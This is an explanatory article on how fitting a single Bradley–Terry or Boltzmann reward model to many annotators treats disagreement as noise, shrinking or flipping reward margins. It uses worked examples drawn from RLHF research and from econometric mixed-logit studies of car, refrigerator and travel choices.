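# How Disagreement Between People Is Mistaken for Noise When One Reward Model Is Fitted to All of Them

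## What does it mean to fit one reward and one level of rationality to many people?

Reward learning estimates a reward function, which gives a numerical score for how good an outcome is, from what people choose or do. Engineers then train a robot or a language model to score well on it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as learning from human feedback instead of the hand-engineered reward that older methods relied on. The usual statistical model describes one person, even though the feedback usually comes from many.

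Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each compare the same two answers to a medical question a hundred times, with enough other work in between that they don't just repeat themselves. Answer A is short and blunt, and answer B is long and hedged. Ana picks A 95 times, and Ben picks B 95 times. An engineer pools the 200 labels, drops the names and fits a model of a single chooser. Half of the labels favour A, so the fitted chooser, unlike Ana or Ben, picks each answer half the time, either because it has no preference or because it chooses too randomly to act on one.

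Ana's five stray answers are noise, which is variation in one person's answers to the same question that no stable preference explains. The gap between Ana and Ben is taste variation, a difference in what people value. A pooled model fits one reward function and one level of randomness to everybody, so it can represent both noise and taste variation only as randomness.

### The Bradley–Terry and Boltzmann models

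In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It found most of its early uses in food technology, marketing research and sport, according to Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, a later review. Every option has a positive strength, and the chance that one option beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. Write r for the logarithm of the strength and the rule becomes

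P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The S-shaped curve on the right is the logistic function. Dividing P by 1 − P and taking the logarithm leaves only a difference, a step that VSNi also sets out in the manual of its statistics package Genstat:

log [P / (1 − P)] = r(A) − r(B).

This difference is the reward margin. At a margin of 0, A is chosen 50% of the time; at 1, 73%; and at 3, about 95%. Ana's choices imply a margin of +2.94, Ben's imply −2.94, and their pooled choices imply 0.

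Engineers train a reward model by using a neural network to compute r and adjusting the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that this is a binary logit model, which economists have fitted to choices of jobs, cars and bus routes since the 1970s.

The Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in physics, adds a multiplier and allows any number of options. In the version of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person chooses option c from a set with probability

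P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over the whole set. With two options this is Bradley–Terry again, except that the log-odds are now β times the margin. The set can also be one that nobody ever lists. A person who shows a robot how to carry a cup across a room has in effect picked one path out of all possible paths, and the same formula applies.

Jeon and colleagues describe β, the rationality coefficient, as a measure of how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. In the limit of infinite β, the person always takes the best option, so each choice becomes a hard constraint on what the reward can be. The temperature is 1/β, so a higher temperature means noisier choices. Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential form. If a person settles for a choice whose reward is, on average, within some tolerance of the best available, the Boltzmann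 formula is the way of choosing that meets this condition with maximum entropy, which means it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. A larger tolerance gives a smaller β.

### The same formula from random utility

Economists arrive at the formula from a different starting point. They suppose that each option j has a utility

U(j) = V(j) + ε(j),

where V is the part that a researcher can model from the option's attributes and ε is everything else. The person picks the option with the highest U. Nothing here requires the person to behave randomly: ε may be perfectly plain to the chooser and random only to the researcher.

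The psychologist Louis Thurstone used a model of this kind in 1927 with normally distributed errors, which gives the probit model. The logistic formula needs the errors ε to follow a Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution, in which the probability that ε falls below x is exp(−exp(−x/τ)), where τ sets the spread.

Write Δ for V(A) − V(B). Option A wins when ε(B) is less than ε(A) + Δ. Hold ε(A) at some value x for the moment. The probability that A wins is then exp(−exp(−(x + Δ)/τ)). Now average this over all the values that x can take, with weights from the Gumbel density. The substitution t = exp(−x/τ) turns the density into exp(−t) and the winning probability into exp(−t · exp(−Δ/τ)), and what remains is an easy integral from 0 to infinity:

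P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−t [1 + exp(−Δ/τ)]) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ)).

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β = 1/τ. Each further option adds an exponential term inside the square bracket, and the integral then gives the general formula. If the errors are independent and share one distribution, the logit formula holds if and only if that distribution is Gumbel. McFadden (1976) reports this result in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, but calls the distribution "Weibull", a name statisticians now use for a different one.

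In this derivation, β is also inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the random part of utility, because a Gumbel error has a standard deviation of about 1.28τ. Econometricians call β the scale parameter.

| Quantity | Machine learning | Econometrics | Game theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an option | reward r | systematic utility V | payoff π |
| Difference between two options | reward margin | utility difference | payoff difference Δπ |
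| Multiplier on value | rationality coefficient β | scale parameter, 1 by convention | rationality parameter λ |
| Its inverse | temperature 1/β | proportional to the standard deviation of ε | 1/λ |
| Weights on attributes | reward weights w | taste coefficients β | none |

The notation can be confusing because β has several meanings. In econometrics, it is a vector of tastes, such as how much a commuter minds ten minutes of waiting. Many RLHF papers use β for the weight on keeping a language model close to the model that training started from. Rawat calls this weight, the KL coefficient, η to avoid the clash.

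### What the pooled model fits

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) spells out the pooling step that most descriptions of RLHF leave implicit. Each annotator has a private utility for every response, and the logistic rule gives the probability that they prefer one response to another. The data reflect the average of these probabilities across annotators, called the pooled win probability, and training fits one scalar reward to that average.

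For a single pair of responses, some reward function always fits if the preference frequency is strictly between 0 and 1, because the difference in reward can be set to the log-odds of that frequency. With three responses, there may be no reward function that fits. Dong and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To fit each comparison, the winner's reward must exceed the loser's by log 2. These differences add up to 3 log 2 around the loop, but under any single reward function they must add up to zero.

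Three annotators with ordinary, perfectly consistent preferences produce exactly this pattern if they rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. If the three comparisons carry equal weight, the best single reward scores all three responses equally, so the fitted chooser again picks between any two of them with equal probability.

Rawat calls the result of pooling people's labels an aggregation rule, because the fitted score depends on who labelled, how often, and under which loss function. The rule applies even if nobody chose it on purpose.

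### Choices identify only β times the reward

Double every reward, halve β, and every choice probability stays where it was. A margin of 2 with β = 1 gives A an 88% chance of winning. So does a margin of 4 with β = 0.5, and so does a margin of 0.5 with β = 4. More data doesn't help, because the two numbers enter the formula only as a product. (Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either, so the overall level of reward is also out of reach.)

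Practitioners deal with this by fixing the scale of the errors. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a program that estimates choice models, explains that the standard logit sets the error variance at π²/6, so each coefficient measures an attribute's effect relative to the spread of the unobserved factors. Dong and colleagues likewise set their Gumbel scale τ to 1. Their model loses no generality, since each annotator's utility can be rescaled to compensate, but a large utility difference can then reflect either a strong preference or little randomness in the annotator's choices.

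Suppose that seven annotators answer like Ana and three like Ben. Answer A wins 68% of the pooled comparisons, a log-odds of 0.75, although each person has a log-odds of 2.94 in one direction or the other. An engineer who fixes β at 1 finds a small reward margin, 0.75. An engineer who fixes the margin at 2.94 finds a low β, about 0.26. The first will conclude that people barely care about bluntness and the second that people are erratic, although both have fitted the same model to the same labels.

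A temperature is therefore meaningful only when something other than the choices sets the reward scale. In game experiments, the money the experimenter pays provides that scale, so Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, can treat λ as a player's level of rationality. The value of λ still depends on the unit of payoff, and falls by a factor of 100 when payoffs are counted in cents instead of dollars. Treating λ as rationality also assumes that players want only money, and not fairness or revenge, for example.

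A calibration reward approximates this in other settings. The researcher adds a bonus of known size to one option, measures how reliably people choose it, and expresses all other margins in units of the bonus. This works to the extent that everyone values the bonus equally and people take no more care with bonus questions than with the rest.

The simplest way to fix the scale of the reward is a norm constraint. If reward is a weighted sum of features, the modeller can force the vector of weights to have length 1, so that β absorbs the scale. But this is only a convention about units and adds no information about people. Someone who cares intensely and someone who hardly cares get weight vectors of the same length, so the fitted β mixes how strongly people feel with how carefully they answer. Without any way to fix the scale, the fit cannot distinguish low rationality from small differences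 in reward between the options.

### Two readings of the logit formula

What, then, is the random part? The two traditions behind the formula give different answers.

The economist Daniel McFadden attributed randomness in choices mainly to differences between people. Earlier consumer theory had used a representative agent, and economists attributed departures from that agent's behaviour to measurement error. In his Nobel lecture, McFadden (2000) contrasts this with unobserved factors "within or across individual agents". In ACCESS Magazine, he explains the mechanism using travellers with different tastes. The costs and other attributes of the alternatives set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, and people on either side of it choose differently. This produces a smooth choice probability across the population even if nobody makes a mistake.

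The other reading is that the randomness lies within one person. Golman traces it to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work of 1959 and describes it as bounded rationality, with errors of perception or of execution. Luce's own approach was more abstract. According to McFadden, he derived the ratio formula from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing two options stay the same when a third becomes available. Errors became central later, in the quantal response models that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced to game theory in 1995. Players in these models try to pick the best strategy but sometimes fail, and they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. As λ grows, play approaches the perfectly rational Nash equilibrium.

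In the basic setting, choice data can't show whether answers vary because one person is inconsistent or because people differ. In his 1976 survey, McFadden calls a single subject who draws a new utility function for every question and then maximises it "formally equivalent" to a sample of people with fixed, differing utility functions who each make one choice. The equivalence depends on that one-choice limit, which a preference dataset comes close to meeting when it has one label per comparison and no record of who gave it. Repeated answers from identifiable people don't meet it, so they offer a way to tell the two explanations apart.

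Offering more options helps only partly in telling disagreement from noise. In McFadden's example, half of people choose a pony and half choose a bicycle. If they are then offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour, the logit formula predicts a third for each option, because it assumes independent errors. If the randomness comes from tastes for animals or machines, the pony should keep its half and the bicycles should split theirs. That result would count against independent errors, but it wouldn't show whether tastes differ between people or drift within each person. A single person who was equally likely each day to prefer ponies or bicycles would produce the same shares.

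Golman acknowledges in a footnote that one player who errs according to the logit rule is formally the same as a population of types with hidden differences in payoff. He uses this device "twice over", once for the errors within each agent and once for the differences between agents. Reading the layer within each agent as mistakes is an interpretation that he stipulates.

### Why the name matters

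A transport planner who wants to know how many people will take the bus doesn't need to know which reading is right, because the share is the same whichever is right. Similarly, the pooled model of the ten annotators correctly predicts a 68% chance that the next label from an annotator drawn at random will be A.

The fitted β causes problems when someone treats it as a fact about people and acts on it. Suppose a learner is trying to work out what Ana wants and considers two hypotheses, that A is better by one unit and that B is better by one unit. A single choice by Ana multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it supports by exp(β). With a margin of one unit, Ana's own β equals her log-odds, 2.94, which gives a factor of 19. The β fitted to all ten annotators on the same scale is 0.75, which gives a factor of only 2.1. A learner using the fitted β would treat Ana's firm answer as weak evidence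 just because three other people disagree with her.

The right fix also depends on whether annotators are careless or disagree with each other. Clearer instructions and more labels per question will improve the estimate if they are careless. If they disagree, more labels only give a more precise measure of the split, and someone still has to decide whose preference should count, or whether the system needs to give everyone the same answer.

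The problem remains even when payoffs are known. Golman studies agents who all face the same payoffs and differ only in λ, which determines how noisily they choose. This is called scale heterogeneity. A single λ fitted to their pooled choices between two actions is still lower than the average of their true values. So even in laboratory experiments with money payoffs, where nobody disagrees about what is worth having, the fitted λ can understate the group's average rationality.

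## Why does disagreement shrink the fitted reward margin?

A pooled model reproduces how often people choose each option overall. Each person's chance of choosing an option is a nonlinear function of how strongly they prefer it, so when people disagree, the reward margin that matches their average choices differs from the average of their individual margins. The fitted margin is usually closer to zero, which represents indifference.

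Write m for one person's margin between options A and B, and σ for the logistic function, so that this person picks A with probability σ(m). When people with different margins label the same pair, A wins with probability p = E[σ(m)], where E stands for the average over people. The fit looks for the reward difference d that makes the labels most probable. Its average loss on this pair is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d)),

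and the slope of this loss in d is σ(d) − p. The loss is smallest where the slope is zero, at σ(d) = p, which gives

pooled margin = log [p / (1 − p)], with p = E[σ(m)].

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that standard training recovers the mean margin only if E[σ(m)] equals σ(E[m]). The two are equal when everyone has the same margin, but otherwise only approximately or by coincidence.

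### Cancellation and attenuation

Suppose that 70% of people have a margin of +2 between two answers and 30% have a margin of −2. Everybody feels equally strongly, and they differ only in direction. Members of the majority pick A 88.1% of the time and members of the minority 11.9% of the time, so

p = 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652,

and the pooled margin is log(0.652/0.348) = 0.63. Every individual margin has a size of 2, and the fitted chooser has less than a third of that.

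Most of the drop here is cancellation, which comes from averaging opposed preferences. The mean margin is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, and an engineer who could read everyone's margins directly would also get 0.8 by averaging them. The rest of the drop, from 0.8 to 0.63, is attenuation, which comes from averaging probabilities instead of margins.

The fitted margin can shrink even when everyone prefers A. Suppose half of the people have a margin of +1 and half have +3, so the mean is 2. They pick A 73.1% and 95.3% of the time, which averages to 84.2% and gives a pooled margin of 1.67. The logistic curve flattens as it rises, so going from +2 to +3 adds 7 percentage points to a person's chance of picking A, while going from +2 to +1 takes away 15. The weaker preferences therefore lower the average more than the stronger ones raise it, which puts the pooled margin below 2.

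For mild disagreement there is a simple correction. Shirali and colleagues expand σ around the mean margin and keep the term that contains the variance of the margins. Translated into log-odds, their expansion says that

pooled margin ≈ μ − ½ tanh(μ/2) × variance,

where μ is the mean margin and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which has the same sign as μ. With half of the people at +1 and half at +3 the variance is 1, and the correction gives 1.62, close to the true 1.67. In the 70/30 example the variance is 3.36 and the correction gives 0.16 where the answer is 0.63. An expansion around the mean is a poor guide when hardly anyone is near the mean.

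Shirali and colleagues argue that the mean is the right thing to compare with. They prove that a single reward for everybody must be a weighted sum of the individual rewards, up to a constant, if its ranking has to be the same for every set of individual rewards consistent with the choices. They take equal weights as the natural case. On that view, cancellation is what a fair average does to opposed preferences, and only attenuation is an error. But the argument holds only if a unit of margin means the same thing for everyone, and choices identify only β times the reward.

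### The ceiling

If everyone in the 70/30 example cared more or made fewer mistakes, the individual margins would grow and so would their mean, but the pooled margin would not grow in proportion.

| Size of each person's margin | Mean margin | Pooled probability of A | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.592 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.652 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.693 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.700 | 0.85 |
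| No errors at all | unlimited | 0.700 | 0.85 |

In the last row, each person gives the same answer every time. A still wins only 70% of the comparisons, because 30% of the people never choose it, so the fitted margin cannot rise above log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If A counts as the better answer, the fitted chooser errs 30% of the time, even though nobody in the group makes mistakes. A 55% majority limits the margin to 0.20, and even a 90% majority limits it to 2.20.

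*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) bases its whole analysis on choosers of this kind. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. Once the context is given, the person always takes the option with the higher utility, and the data look random only because the context varies. The framework can also represent ordinary error, as a hidden disturbance to each utility. This is mathematically convenient, but it puts disagreement and noise into the same variable.

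### When margins follow a normal distribution

Real groups rarely divide into two blocks, so it is more natural to assume that margins follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The average of the logistic curve over this distribution has no closed form, but the average of the probit curve does.

In a probit model a person picks A when m + e is greater than zero, where e is a normal error with a variance of 1. If m also varies normally across people, then m + e is normal with mean μ and variance 1 + s², so

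P(A) = Φ(μ / √(1 + s²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit margin shrinks from μ to μ/√(1 + s²). The variance of people's tastes and the variance of their errors enter as a single sum, so a pooled probit model handles disagreement in exactly the same way as extra noise.

The logistic version borrows this result. The curve σ(x) stays within about one percentage point of Φ(0.588x). Substituting one curve for the other, averaging, and substituting back gives

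pooled margin ≈ μ / √(1 + 0.346 s²),

where 0.346 is the square of 0.588. Zeger, Liang and Albert (1988) used this approximation in *Models for Longitudinal Data*, a paper about repeated measurements on the same people, to relate the effect of a variable on an individual to its effect on the population average. They give the constant 0.588 as 16√3/(15π).

With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 2/√2.38, or about 1.3. Numerical integration gives 1.24, so the approximation slightly understates the shrinkage here. The average size of a margin in this group, ignoring its sign, is 2.33. Only 16% of the group prefer B, so cancellation lowers that only to 2. Attenuation then removes another 0.76. In the 70/30 example, cancellation removed 1.2 and attenuation 0.17. An engineer can't tell from a shrunken margin alone which of the two is responsible.

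### Contested pairs shrink more

People disagree more about some things than others, so disagreement shrinks some margins more than others. If it divided every margin by the same number, the pooled model would simply have a higher temperature, which would do little harm to a ranking.

Suppose that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy or bluntness. Let w be one person's weights and δ the difference in features between two options, so that the person's margin is w·δ. If the weights vary normally across people, with mean w̄ and covariance matrix Σ, the margin for this pair is normal with mean w̄·δ and variance δᵀΣδ. The approximation then becomes

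pooled margin ≈ w̄·δ / √(1 + 0.346 δᵀΣδ).

The denominator varies from pair to pair. It equals 1 when the two options differ only on features that everyone values alike, and it grows as they differ more on features that people value differently. A single temperature can't account for this variation because it divides every margin by the same number. Econometricians have the same problem when they leave taste variation out of a logit model.

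Suppose a question has three answers. C is the plain answer. B adds a factual correction to C, which everyone values at 0.9. A is a blunter version of C. People value the bluntness at 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so many dislike it. The mean rewards are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Pooled probability | Pooled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
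| A over C | 1.0 | 2 | 0.648 | 0.61 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0 | 0.711 | 0.90 |
| A over B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.515 | 0.06 |

A beats C, B beats C and A beats B, which matches the order of their mean rewards. But the margins are inconsistent. B leads C by 0.90 and A leads C by 0.61, which implies that B leads A by 0.29, yet in the direct comparison A leads B by 0.06. When the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting single reward is about 0.73 for A, 0.77 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore ranks B first even though A has the highest mean reward, and more labels would only strengthen the evidence for that wrong ranking.

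*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a reversal with the same algebra but a different cause. In its model, an annotator's log-odds are the true margin times a multiplier for how well the annotator can see the difference in the time available. A multiplier shared by all pairs only rescales the reward, but when multipliers vary between pairs, the log-odds generally don't sum to zero around a loop of comparisons, in which case no single reward can reproduce them. In the example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for a small ε. Every majority is correct, yet the fit gives B a score of 3.33ε and A only 2.67ε. Disagreement about taste also produces multipliers that vary between pairs, even when all annotators are fully attentive.

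Giving each prompt its own temperature wouldn't solve this. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies a model in which the noise scale varies between prompts but is the same for all answers to a given prompt. In that model, we can infer only the reward gap divided by the prompt's scale from people's choices, but this doesn't change the order of the answers within a prompt. In the bluntness example, the shrinkage differs between the three answers even though they all belong to the same prompt.

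Making the reward model larger doesn't fix this either. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's loss above the unavoidable minimum into two parts. One comes from responses that the model's internal representation doesn't distinguish, and the other from pooled preferences that no single reward can fit. They prove a lower bound on each part. Under a mild assumption, the first bound falls and the second rises as the representation gets richer, because distinguishing more responses also exposes more conflicting comparisons. In their experiments, which include three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

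Xing looked for this kind of misfit in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log-odds that runs in loops, which no single score can produce, made up 4.2% of the total by a sum-of-squares measure. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The result is fairly fragile, since the p-value rises to 0.06 when ties are counted as half a win. The misfit was also small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison. Xing reads it as consistent with limited attention but notes that pooling over annotators and prompts could also produce it. The votes are therefore evidence against a single exact score, but they don't show that taste variation is the reason.

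### When the pooled margin is too large or has the wrong sign

The pooled margin always lies between the smallest and largest individual margins, because σ is increasing and an average can't fall outside the range of the numbers averaged. It can be above or below the mean of the individual margins.

Shrinkage is guaranteed when the margins are spread symmetrically around their mean. For one person at μ + k and another at μ − k, the pooled margin works out as

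μ + log [(1 + xc) / (x + c)], with x = exp(−μ) and c = cosh k,

where cosh k is the average of exp(k) and exp(−k). If μ is positive and k isn't zero, then x is below 1 and c is above 1, so the fraction lies between x and 1 and the pooled margin lies between 0 and μ. Any symmetric distribution, the normal included, consists of such pairs, so it too keeps the sign of the mean and shrinks its size. The pooled margin also can't exceed the mean in size when everyone is on the same side, as with the people at +1 and +3.

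A small group with a strong opposed preference can make the pooled margin larger than the mean instead of smaller. Suppose 90% of people have a margin of +2 and 10% have a margin of −17. The mean is only 0.1, but the pooled margin is 1.34. Someone at −5 already picks B more than 99% of the time, so a stronger preference barely changes the labels. If the minority were at −5, the mean would be 1.3 and the pooled margin 1.35. Moving them to −17 lowers the mean by 1.2 but the pooled margin by only about 0.004.

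The pooled margin can also have the wrong sign. If 60% of people have a margin of +2 for A over B and 40% have a margin of −5, the mean is −0.8, so B is better on average. But the pooled probability of choosing A is 0.531, which gives a pooled margin of +0.12. A language model trained to score well on this reward would move towards A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The information matters a great deal to the low-income minority. Including it would raise average utility, but a reward model fitted to the pooled labels gives a higher score to leaving it out. If 80% of users are well off and nobody makes mistakes, the pooled margin against mentioning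 the grant is log 4, or 1.39, however much the other 20% stand to lose. If people could report their utilities, a regression on those would recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that intensity should always count in full, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A cap on each person's influence may even be desirable, but in the pooled model it is a by-product of the logistic curve.

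The sign can flip even without extreme numbers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of reader judge summaries. The first type gives a long summary 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second gives short 4, medium 1 and long 0, and the third gives medium 1 and the other two 0. Long summaries average 1.33 and medium ones 1. But in a direct comparison medium beats long 50.3% of the time, because two types mildly prefer medium and the first type's strong preference for long counts as one vote. With many options, the fitted order follows the Borda count, which is each option's average chance of beating a random rival (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

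The fit can improve when people choose more noisily. In the 60/40 case, if everyone's β falls by half, the margins become +1 and −2.5, and the pooled margin changes from +0.12 to −0.12, so its sign now agrees with the mean. How often people err shows how strongly they feel, so if they never err, their choices show only which response they prefer. Shirali and colleagues find the same effect in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In an example with two types of user and three responses, doubling the temperature of the users' choices reverses DPO's ranking of two responses, although the users' rewards stay the same. The new ranking agrees with the average rewards.

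This assumes that every label counts separately. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems instead reduce the labels on a comparison to a majority verdict before training, which discards the split as noise. In the 70/30 example, a majority vote among three randomly drawn annotators favours A 72% of the time. The fitted margin is then 0.95, above the mean of 0.8, and it grows without limit as the panel gets larger. Majority voting therefore makes the margin too large instead of too small, and the margin still contains no information about how strongly the minority feels.

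Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator can recover the mean from anonymous labels, or even the ranking by average reward. For example, members of the 60/40 group choose A in 53.1% of comparisons, and so do members of a group who all have a margin of +0.12. No method can distinguish the two groups from the labels alone, even though the mean margin is −0.8 in the first and +0.12 in the second.

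How often the ranking is wrong depends on the population. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and used them to relabel a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They then trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on the anonymous labels. The model ranked responses in the same order as the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases. When they trained instead on labels that all three types had agreed on, it did so in 93.9%. The 4.3-point gap suggests that pooling these users' labels reversed a modest number of pairs, though users who differ only in their preferences about length are a simple population.

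## What happens to a logit model when differences in taste are left out?

Econometricians know the shrinkage of reward margins as a problem of scale. Their models estimate a coefficient for each attribute of an option, such as price or travel time, and most of these coefficients are closer to zero when the model leaves out differences in taste. Researchers can check this by fitting the same choices with a second model that lets the coefficients vary from person to person.

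### How taste variation ends up in the error term

Suppose that person i gives option j the utility

U(i, j) = w(i)·x(j) + ε(i, j),

where x(j) lists the option's attributes, w(i) holds this person's weights on them and ε is a Gumbel error. Now split the weights into the population average w̄ and a personal deviation d(i):

U(i, j) = w̄·x(j) + [d(i)·x(j) + ε(i, j)].

A standard logit estimates only one set of weights, so everything in the square bracket becomes its error term, which varies more than ε alone. The model fixes its error variance at π²/6, so fitting it divides utility by a constant c, the ratio of the bracket's standard deviation to that of ε. The fitted weights are then about w̄/c instead of w̄.

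With two options, the difference between two Gumbel errors has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. If differences in taste add another 3.29 to the variance of the utility difference, the total variance doubles. The standard deviation then grows by a factor of c = √2, and each coefficient shrinks to about 0.7 of what it would be without those differences.

The single divisor is only an approximation, because the bracket no longer follows a Gumbel distribution and contested pairs shrink more than others.

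A mixed logit keeps d(i) out of the error term by estimating how the weights vary across people. For any given weights w, the chance of choosing option j is the ordinary logit formula, L(j; w). The model averages this over the distribution of weights f(w):

P(j) = ∫ L(j; w) f(w) dw.

The integral usually has no closed form, so a program estimates it by drawing many values of w and averaging the logit formula over them. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, prove that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate any model in which people maximise a random utility as closely as one likes. They add that the theorem gives no practical guidance on which distribution of tastes to use.

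### Car buyers in California

Brownstone and Train (1999), in *Forecasting new product penetration with flexible substitution patterns*, fitted a standard logit and a mixed logit to a survey of 4,654 Californian households. Each respondent read about three hypothetical vehicles that ran on different fuels (petrol, electricity, methanol or compressed natural gas), with a choice of two body types for each, and picked one of the six combinations. The mixed logit used the same attributes as the standard one, but also let households' tastes for electric vehicles, natural gas vehicles, vehicle size and luggage space vary, each with a normal distribution.

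| Attribute | Standard logit | Mixed logit | Mixed ÷ standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (divided by log income) | −0.185 | −0.264 | 1.43 |
| Range | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.48 |
| Seconds to reach 30 mph | −0.716 | −1.062 | 1.48 |
| Operating cost | −0.768 | −1.224 | 1.59 |
| Size | 0.935 | 1.435 | 1.53 |
| Luggage space | 0.501 | 1.702 | 3.40 |
| Being electric | −0.179 | −1.032 | 5.77 |
| Being a sports car | 0.637 | 0.700 | 1.10 |
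| Being a van | −0.799 | −0.816 | 1.02 |

Brownstone and Train write that they expected the mixed logit to have larger coefficients than the standard logit. The standard logit puts all the randomness in one error term, while the mixed logit moves part of it into the taste terms, which leaves a smaller error. Because the error must have the same fixed variance in both models, the standard logit scales utility, and therefore its coefficients, down relative to the mixed logit. Brownstone and Train report that Revelt and Train (1998) found the same result in *Mixed Logit With Repeated Choices*, a study of households choosing appliances.

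Economists care more about the ratios of coefficients than their size, because dividing a coefficient by the price coefficient gives willingness to pay. Several ratios are similar in the standard and mixed logits. The ratio of the price coefficient to the range coefficient is 0.529 in the standard logit and 0.511 in the mixed logit, and the ratio of range to acceleration is 0.489 in both. Brownstone and Train suggest that researchers who only want to estimate willingness to pay may not need the mixed logit, although they cite one earlier study in which the ratios differed substantially.

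Their estimates support that advice for only some attributes. The ratio of luggage space to price rises from 2.7 to 6.4, while the ratio for vans falls from 4.3 to 3.1.

Households disagree about luggage space. Its weight has an estimated standard deviation of 5.99 around a mean of 1.70, which implies that 39% of households would prefer less of it. Brownstone and Train point out that people who use a car for commuting need less luggage space than people who use one for holidays, and that respondents may have read the figure as a clue to the size of the whole vehicle. One would expect a large rise in the luggage space coefficient if the standard logit most shrinks the coefficients of attributes people disagree about. Households also disagreed widely about size, though, and that coefficient rose no more than the others, which doesn't fit the pattern. The coefficient for being electric rose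 most, by a factor of 5.77, but this means little because the standard logit estimate was only about one standard error from zero.

The estimates for body types barely changed, probably because the survey let respondents compare two body types of the same vehicle. A respondent's opinion of electric cars counted equally for both, so disagreement about fuel added nothing to the error in that comparison.

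The mixed logit's results also depend on the assumed distribution of tastes. Brownstone and Train first used normal distributions for eleven coefficients. Under some scenarios, the model then predicted that a 20% rise in the price of large petrol cars would attract buyers, because a normal distribution always gives some households a liking for high prices. They switched to distributions that allow only one sign for the coefficients of attributes such as price, and got estimates about the same size as those in the table.

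The size of a coefficient is even less informative when the models assume different error variances. Brownstone and Train's probit, which has the same taste variation as their mixed logit, gives a price coefficient of −0.184, almost exactly the standard logit's value. Separating taste variation from the error made the coefficients larger in magnitude, but a probit fixes the error variance at a smaller number, which happened to shrink them by about as much.

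Rescaling can't recover opposed tastes that have cancelled out. *Incentives for Appliance Efficiency in a Competitive Energy Environment*, by Revelt and Train, analyses 6,081 choices between refrigerators, some with a rebate, made by 401 customers of a Californian electricity company. The rebate's effect beyond the money it saved had a mean coefficient of only 0.02, but a standard deviation across customers of 1.30, equivalent to about $106 off the purchase price. Revelt and Train suggest that some customers took the rebate as proof that the company believed its claims about energy savings, while others took it as a sign that the appliances couldn't sell on merit. A model with a single coefficient for everyone would probably estimate this effect as near zero, and rescaling would leave it there.

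### Train trips and dangerous crossings

*The random parameters (or mixed) logit model*, part of the documentation for the R package mlogit, gives two more comparisons. In the first, people chose between two hypothetical train trips. In the standard logit, the coefficients are 0.285 for price and 0.738 for an hour of travel. A positive coefficient means that people prefer less of the attribute. In the mixed logit, the coefficients for time, changes of train and comfort vary between people. The mean coefficient for time rises to 1.108, and the printed ratio of the time coefficient to the price coefficient implies that the price coefficient rises to 0.392.

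The price coefficient therefore grew by 38% and the time coefficient by 50%, but their ratio rose by only 9%, from 2.59 to 2.82. A test of the standard logit against the mixed logit leaves no real doubt that tastes varied. The two models give much the same value for an hour of travel, but they would lead to different conclusions if the coefficients were read as strength of feeling.

The second comparison is less reassuring. It uses León and Miguel's data on travellers between Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone, and its airport. The travellers could take a ferry, helicopter, water taxi or hovercraft, all of which had had fatal accidents in recent years. Letting the weights on cost and risk vary between travellers roughly doubles the cost coefficient, from −0.0095 to −0.0187, but moves the coefficient on the risk of dying only from −0.094 to −0.103.

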